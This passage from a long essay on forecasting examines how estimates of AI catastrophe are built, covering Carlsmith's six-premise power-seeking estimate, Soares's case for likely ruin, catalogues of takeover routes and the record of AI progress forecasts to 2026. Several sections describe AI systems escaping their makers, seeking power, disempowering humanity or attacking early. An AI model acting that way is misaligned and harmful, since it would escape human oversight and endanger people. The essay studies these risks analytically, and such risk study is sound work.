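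The length of a takeoff meets neither condition. No machine draws it from a list of times, and *Typical Worlds* (2019) notes that the division of possibilities that seems natural often depends only on one's interests. There are also reasons to favour the interval from a week to a century. People design chips, raise money, build data centres and run experiments on timescales of weeks to decades, and an AI that needed any of these would have to wait. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could take over or rent existing computers. That may be true, but it is an argument about AI and computers, so someone who relies on it is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

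People may also pay attention to a possibility for a good reason. Physicists in 1939 were interested in a uranium chain reaction because they had evidence that it might work. Anyone who dismissed it as one of countless conceivable reactions would have ignored that evidence. The same applies to any technology that people are trying to build, because engineers do not choose their designs at random.

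A forecaster who cannot count the alternatives can still check whether an antiprediction holds on several scales. For example, the claim that a takeoff will not last between three and four weeks holds under all four distributions in the first table, where the probability of that interval is about 2% or less. The probability is about 1% if all speeds up to one takeoff per day are equally likely, and about 0.2% under the maximum-entropy prior with an average of ten years. The forecaster can therefore be confident in this claim without knowing which scale is right. Yudkowsky's interval has a probability of 6% on one scale and 99.8% on another, so his claim needs supporting evidence about AI.

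## Many steps or many routes: the dispute over AI catastrophe estimates

Some people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by breaking the argument for it into steps, estimating the chance of each, and multiplying. Others list the ways a catastrophe could happen and estimate the chance that at least one will. Someone with perfectly consistent beliefs would get the same answer either way, but people who agree on most of the background have reached answers from under 3% to over 90%.

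### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate by multiplication. He asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. He considered AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, can make plans, and understands how power would help it carry them out. If such an AI had goals its makers did not intend, it might try to take power from people.

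Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying them is therefore correct even if they are not independent. The last column adds ten percentage points to each, up to a limit of 99%:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
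| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 99% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **12.5%** |

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each premise more than doubles the result, though few people would consider ten points a serious disagreement about any one premise. Subtracting ten points from each reduces the result to 1.6%. Using Carlsmith's own lowest and highest plausible figures, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

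The first two premises alone could account for much of that increase. A reader in late 2026 might consider both settled, since companies are spending heavily on AI agents that already outperform experts at some research. If nothing learned since 2021 changes the probabilities of the other four premises, their product is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

Carlsmith described his 5% as a lower bound, because AI could take power even if one of the premises were false. He thought this might add a percentage point or two. But he also thought the estimate might be too high, because his argument felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future like this are generally wrong.

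### Silver's six stages and the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a probability by multiplying the chances of many steps usually get an answer that is too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%.

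Trump won the nomination. The online article *multiple stage fallacy* describes several errors that can make such a product too small:

- **People don't update enough on the earlier stages.** By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.
- **They overlook other routes.** Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight never happened.
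- **They avoid probabilities near 100%.** The markets' 75% required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, which would have sounded overconfident.
- **They can always add stages.** A person who wants a small number can keep dividing the path until the product is small enough.

The first error can be very large when the stages share a common cause. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. At the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, but his chance of passing all six is about 27% (half of 0.9^6), not 1.6% (0.5^6). After he has passed four, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

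Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable in August 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Silver raised the figure to about 5% a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and after the race he wrote that his site had got it "basically" wrong, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. NECSI's *a lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* raises a better objection, which is that every candidate faces difficulties. If each of the 17 major candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, although the party was certain to nominate somebody.

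Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far, because some outcomes do require many things to happen. O'Neill's plan for space colonies is one example. A reader who multiplied the chances of its five claims would have forecast better than one who simply found the plan convincing.

### Soares's criticism of Carlsmith

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around 50%, so an argument with n steps ends up near 1 in 2^n, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares suspected that it reflected the argument's format more than the evidence.

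Carlsmith had anticipated this criticism by condensing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which still multiply to about 5%. The match between the two estimates is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith was trying to keep his answers consistent and had become used to thinking in six steps.

Soares's figures for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was prone to the fallacy too. But doubling the number of steps changed his answer by only eight points, whereas he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart on the same three steps. Most of their disagreement was therefore about AI. Soares thought it would be very hard to build AI with safe goals, and that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone.

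Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties and making any common cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, that premise would have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

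He also doubted that his premises missed many routes. Almost any story in which AI takes over includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power, and most include strong incentives and a hard technical problem. He did not think stories without those last two features made up nearly half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his 5% would become about 10%, still far from 77%.

### Survival as the outcome that needs many steps

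Soares's deeper objection was to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires six things to happen and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks instead that many things must go right for humanity to survive. He illustrated this with three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the danger seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival.

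That figure depends on all three being necessary, as Carlsmith pointed out. If humanity would still have a 30% chance of surviving with at least one missing, its overall chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, sets out a longer list and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He groups his requirements under three headings:

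- The state of the world must allow a responsible organisation enough time to build safe AI and use it to prevent others from building dangerous AI.
- Researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, which means noticing every fatal difficulty early enough to deal with it.
- The organisation must recognise false solutions, heed warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

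Soares acknowledges that a reader could accuse him of the same fallacy in reverse. His requirements are correlated because all of them depend on how competently people handle AI. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however many requirements there are. His pessimism therefore rests mainly on his low opinion of that competence, and his chief evidence is how governments handled the COVID-19 pandemic. One commenter, titotal, objected that the list also assumes without argument that an early AI that turned against people would defeat them.

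The same dispute resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, found three explicit and two implicit premises in the book, and so read it as a conjunction. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog went further and assigned numbers. He listed five things that could each prevent a catastrophe, with a probability for each in case the others failed:

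| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives the AI acceptable goals | 70% |
| Better methods succeed where ordinary training fails | 70% |
| People catch a dangerous AI in time and ban such systems | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. If each is ten percentage points less likely to work, the chance rises to 7.2%.

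The MIRI researcher Max Harms replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy again. The blogger had said he was conditioning each stage on the earlier ones, but Harms doubted that he had done so thoroughly enough, because he had also appealed to general uncertainty about each stage. Harms showed that the same habit can make a catastrophe look likely. If someone splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, the chance of extinction comes to 63% (1 − 0.99^100), but the fact that 99% sounds modest is not a good reason to believe that result.

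Harms also named routes that the five stages leave out, such as a single rogue AI among many safe ones, or people gradually losing influence to machines. Another is deliberate misuse, which the blogger had considered separately and estimated at about three times his 2.6% figure.

### Catalogues of routes

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala has made the most systematic attempt to list routes. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that most discussion concerned one story, in which a superintelligent AI escapes from its makers and takes over the world. He accepted that critics were right to call this story too specific. His answer was to divide it into parts and list alternatives for each:

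- **Strategic advantage:** enough to dominate the world, or only enough to do catastrophic damage
- **Source of the AI's abilities:** a rapid takeoff by one AI, a takeoff by many together, a few dangerous skills such as biological warfare, or a gradual shift of power from people to machines
- **Freedom to act:** the AI escapes, its owners release it, or it stays confined but people follow all its advice
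- **Number of AIs:** one or several

These choices produce 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, even without Sotala's finer subdivisions. In one of his scenarios, companies keep handing decisions to profitable AI until nobody can do without it. In another, several weak AIs attack early because each expects a stronger rival to act first.

The catalogue is a good answer to critics who think a flaw in one story refutes the whole danger. But the number 48 does not measure risk, because each combination is a detailed scenario that may be very unlikely. Sotala also counted routes to a broader range of disasters than Carlsmith did, including any that kill at least ten million people. In the scenario with the weak AIs, people eventually regain control.

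*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) classifies futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. Four of its five pathways involve an intention to kill, by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, and the fifth is unintentional. Critch notes that humanity must, by definition, prevent all five to survive. That would be equally true if each pathway had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Support theory predicts that merely naming the five pathways will make this outcome seem more probable.

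### Routes that share a premise

The main objection to adding up routes is that they often depend on the same condition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it cannot recover. Suppose that both require AI to become much more powerful, which has a 50% chance, and that each route then has a 40% chance. Each route has a 20% chance overall, so adding a third like them would bring the sum to 60%, even though the chance that any of them happens cannot exceed 50%.

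Each of the two routes has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Adding them gives 40%, and treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the routes are independent only once AI has become powerful, both answers are too high, and the chance of at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 32%.

The error is small with two routes but grows as the list gets longer:

| Number of such routes | Correct probability | Treated as fully independent | Added up |
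|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 46% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 89% | 200% |

The correct figure can never exceed 50%, because every route requires AI to become powerful. Justifying a higher figure would take evidence that AI will become powerful, since adding an eleventh route would not raise this limit.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on AI and economic growth, contains a formula that handles this properly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as:

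p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The other two are the probabilities of two failures, either of which would make a takeover disastrous. Both terms contain p₁p₂, so the total cannot exceed p₁p₂. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second term to cases where the first failure has not happened, so nothing is counted twice. But the formula counts every future without an AI takeover as safe, so it excludes Kasirzadeh's gradual route unless that route ends in a takeover.

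*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids that gap by dividing existential outcomes into those that follow a specified AI catastrophe and those that occur without it. The two probabilities can be added without assuming independence, because no future belongs to both groups. Anyone who leaves out the second group is assuming its probability is zero.

Routes can also work against each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about several ways AI could go badly, points out that restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies may prevent some disasters but makes it easier for a small group to seize power. If the two routes in the example could never both happen, their combined probability would be the full 40%.

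### Upper and lower bounds

Carlsmith's method tends to underestimate the risk because it omits some routes to catastrophe, while a method that starts from routes to survival tends to overestimate it. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne begin with the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each of their four survival stories, one of these premises is false. AI might stop improving for technical reasons, governments might ban further development, powerful AI might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

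If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones fail, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9^4, or about 66%. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore use the same list and easily see which probabilities they disagree on.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive in some way not on the list, for instance because safe AIs restrain dangerous ones. The method would then give only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a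 civilisation build powerful AI.

### How the Manhattan Project separated uranium

It's often easier to predict that engineers will achieve something than how they will do it. *Technology Forecasting*, by the writer Gwern, argues that pessimists go wrong by treating one method as the only one, when a technology needs just one of many possible methods to work. One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War.

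A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions but is about 1% heavier. The project's scientists considered four ways to exploit that small difference in weight:

- **Gaseous diffusion:** pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster
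- **Electromagnetic separation:** bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets, which deflect the lighter atoms more
- **Thermal diffusion:** placing a liquid uranium compound between a hot and a cold surface, so that the lighter molecules gather near the hot one
- **Centrifuges:** spinning the gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outwards

Suppose a forecaster in 1942 gave a 90% chance that a practical amount of uranium-235 would explode, and gave each method an independent 40% chance of producing enough of it in time. The forecaster's probabilities would be:

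| Prediction | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one method leads to a bomb | 0.9 × (1 − 0.6^4) | 78% |
| Gaseous diffusion leads to a bomb | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| Gaseous diffusion does, and the other three fail | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6^3 | 8% |

The forecaster could reasonably expect a bomb while doubting every detailed account of how the project would make one. None of these predictions matched what happened. The project's leaders gave up on centrifuges in 1942, and in 1945 the operators ran the other three methods in sequence, with each plant enriching the uranium further. The Hiroshima bomb used this uranium. The project also made plutonium in reactors, which avoided the separation problem, and used it in the Nagasaki bomb. Decades later, centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium.

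Having several methods helped because they could fail for different reasons and the government paid for all of them. But all four would have been useless if their shared premise had been false, for example if a bomb had needed hundreds of tons of uranium-235. The rival designs for space colonies did not make a colony much more likely, because all of them needed cheap launches and somebody to pay.

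Gwern accepts that multiplying the probabilities of steps is valid when a law of physics rules out the goal, or when every method has to pass through the same bottleneck. But his examples of success are not a fair sample. The Manhattan Project, the Moon landings and Edison's light bulb are famous because they worked, so they don't show how often people have tried many methods and failed with all of them.

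The comparison with AI catastrophe is also imperfect, because engineers wanted a bomb and tried another method when one failed, whereas hardly anyone is trying to cause a catastrophe. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would search for a route itself. If he is right, blocking a few routes would offer little protection. But most of the routes depend on people building such an AI, and he and Carlsmith disagree most about whether they will.

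## Cautious forecasts of AI progress since 2022 and how they did

Carlsmith doubted his own argument partly because he suspected that specific visions of the future are generally wrong. In 2022, many participants in a large forecasting tournament distrusted dramatic predictions about AI for the same reason. Enough of the tournament's questions now have answers to show that this distrust made their AI forecasts less accurate.

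### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people who had predicted short-term events accurately in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, who typically studied threats such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics at universities, laboratories or think tanks.

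Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and new forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Each team also wrote down its main arguments, which Rose Hadshar summarised with the institute. Several teams cited failed past predictions as a reason to expect slow progress. One mentioned Kurzweil's bold claims about human-level AI, and another wrote that AI experts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Others disagreed, pointing out that AI had recently reached milestones sooner than expected. The teams made both arguments before the forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

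Forecasters were also asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Some argued that meeting all four conditions would be much harder than meeting some of them. The median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060, and the median AI expert in 2046. The argument is valid for that question, but it doesn't apply to predictions about a single test score.

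### What the forecasters expected from AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

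| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat these as forecasts that each result would occur, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58 (lower is better). Forecasting 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The 2.3% probability given to the Olympiad result was in effect a confident denial, much like those about flight and atomic energy before 1945.

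These four errors are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because better language models caused all of them. But other contests had similar results. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

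Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI. A study published by Open Philanthropy looked at an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little. However, the forecasts were only slightly better than chance, so they had errors in both directions.

### Where caution worked

The tournament's participants expected too much from climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The superforecasters' more cautious forecasts were closer on both questions, although their carbon-capture forecast was still 32 times the actual amount.

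Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

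### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well share a view of the distant future. So far they don't, since the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they do not expect the outcome to embarrass them soon. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not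 particularly extreme.

Short-term results can help settle the dispute only if the two groups gave them different probabilities. The experts considered the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the other group did (8.6 / 2.3). Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should therefore now give the experts' view a probability of about 79% (3.7 / 4.7). But this is evidence about how fast AI improves, and a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control.

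### The AI 2025 survey

In late 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would develop over the following year. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, so they did not represent AI researchers in general.

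Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last two columns below show how far those forecasts missed, and how far someone would have missed by predicting that nothing would change:

| What respondents predicted | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
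| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 26 points |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | 48 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point | 39 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14bn | $26bn |
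| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The no-change rule is more accurate than the survey's median only on public concern. It does somewhat better on two benchmarks if we start from the scores of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, which scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. Even then, it misses by 9 and 17 points, more than the median did.

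The respondents' errors had different causes. Many who overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score expected it to approach the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an old starting figure. According to Epoch AI, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion on an annualised basis (one month's revenue times twelve) at the end of 2024. But respondents often expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year.

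Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time, and most of the error came from the weapons forecast.

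People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. They predicted higher benchmark scores, but as the table shows, higher forecasts were more accurate for OSWorld and less accurate for SWE-bench Verified.

### When to expect little change

Predicting little change works well for rare events. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 possible disasters that each have a 5% chance of happening, and one of them happens. A person who says 0% every time has a Brier score of 0.05, where lower is better. A perfectly informed forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, only slightly better. Someone who finds the disasters vivid and gives each one 20% scores 0.07. Many of the 2022 tournament's questions were like this, which helps explain why its participants could not beat the no-change rule.

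The rule also works for quantities that change slowly relative to the forecast period. Tetlock and colleagues chose national borders and the list of nuclear powers for *Long range subjective probability*, a study of forecasts over decades, because both rarely change. Even for such quantities, the rule becomes less reliable as the forecast period grows. If a border has a 1% chance of moving each year, it has only a 78% chance of staying in place for 25 years (0.99^25).

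The rule can fail within months on a steep trend. Suppose an AI system scores 2% on a test and the score doubles every six months. After two and a half years, the score will be 64%. A forecaster who assumes no change will predict 2%, and one who sees the first rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points every six months will predict 12%.

Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he made a similar mistake. He did not fully appreciate that on such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In early 2025, he was also unsure whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace it had reached in 2024 or return to its earlier pace. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

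Extending a trend can also mislead, as the forecasts of ever-faster aircraft showed. A test score cannot double again once it passes 50%, and any technology may run into an obstacle. A sensible forecaster in 2022 could have doubted that language models would keep improving, but giving the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance required near-certainty that progress would slow or would not extend to difficult mathematics. The history of failed scenarios could not justify that confidence, because most of those scenarios required many things to happen together, while the Olympiad question required only one result, from any laboratory using any method.

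### Two public scorecards

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By its own count, 33 of its 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partial successes and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial successes.

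The predictions came without probabilities. The writers also grade themselves, which matters most for the partial successes. They graded five of the ten predictions from 2025 as partial successes and only two as full hits. They defend their overall hit rate by saying that they choose unlikely events, and that predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. This had not happened a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was also too early. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75%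 and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, though each group had only four predictions.

Some forecasts were also wrong because they were too cautious. In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline because companies would struggle to find customers. The report later recorded a rise from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Its cautious prediction that no competitor would seriously threaten the chip company Nvidia was correct.

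The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI 2025 survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave the easier ones about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%. In August, she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

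| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make a long game of high quality: not done |
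| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: unclear |

The two models gave different answers about the birthday party. According to one, an AI had probably organised such a party without anybody documenting it, but Cotra sided with the more sceptical answer before settling on "unclear". She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, although people she respected had told her in January that she was too optimistic.

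The mathematics paper looks much less doubtful in December than it did in August. As Todd recounts, OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. These results are more than good enough for a top journal. The remaining doubt is whether AI can meet Cotra's requirement that it write the paper from scratch, since some of her readers thought AI could not yet explain its research well enough.

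If the paper counts as a success, Cotra's other August verdicts stand, and "close" and "unclear" are treated as failures, then AI has completed three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, giving her a Brier score of 0.22. If the party and the short film also succeed by the end of December, her score will improve to 0.10. Perfect calibration would mean four easier successes and one harder one, so her probabilities of 80% for the easier tasks and 20% for the harder ones look reasonable either way, but ten predictions are too few to establish this.

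Cotra's numerical forecasts were more clearly too low. In the January post on Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that by the end of the year, AI could complete half of the programming tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, she considered this too conservative. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research during 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of it. Neither had happened by early December.

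### Forecasts overtaken by December 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the first results of the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of several hundred experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked them about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved five problems in a test set of only 15, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

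Other forecasts had also fallen behind by late 2026:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
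| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thought original mathematics might be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. This reason was plausible and more specific than a general distrust of bold predictions, but he now considers the estimate far too low.

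The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, tended to expect progress too soon. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Cautious forecasts also did well on the wider economy. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd, who agreed with them, saw none by October 2026.

Superforecasters have since become less cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster predicted that AI would first be able to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert predicted. The institute will test the 2022 tournament's forecasts again in 2030 by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has declared that human-level general AI exists. The tournament's superforecasters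 gave this a 1% chance. Its AI experts gave it 9%, but only five of them answered.

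## Two detailed AI scenarios: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

Tournaments and surveys usually ask forecasters about one result at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who disagreed with Aird about failed denials, has instead written two scenarios that each describe a whole future. He published the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, and nearly all of it can now be checked against events. He wrote the second, *AI 2027*, with four other people in 2025, and the year in its title is about to begin.

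### The 2021 scenario, year by year

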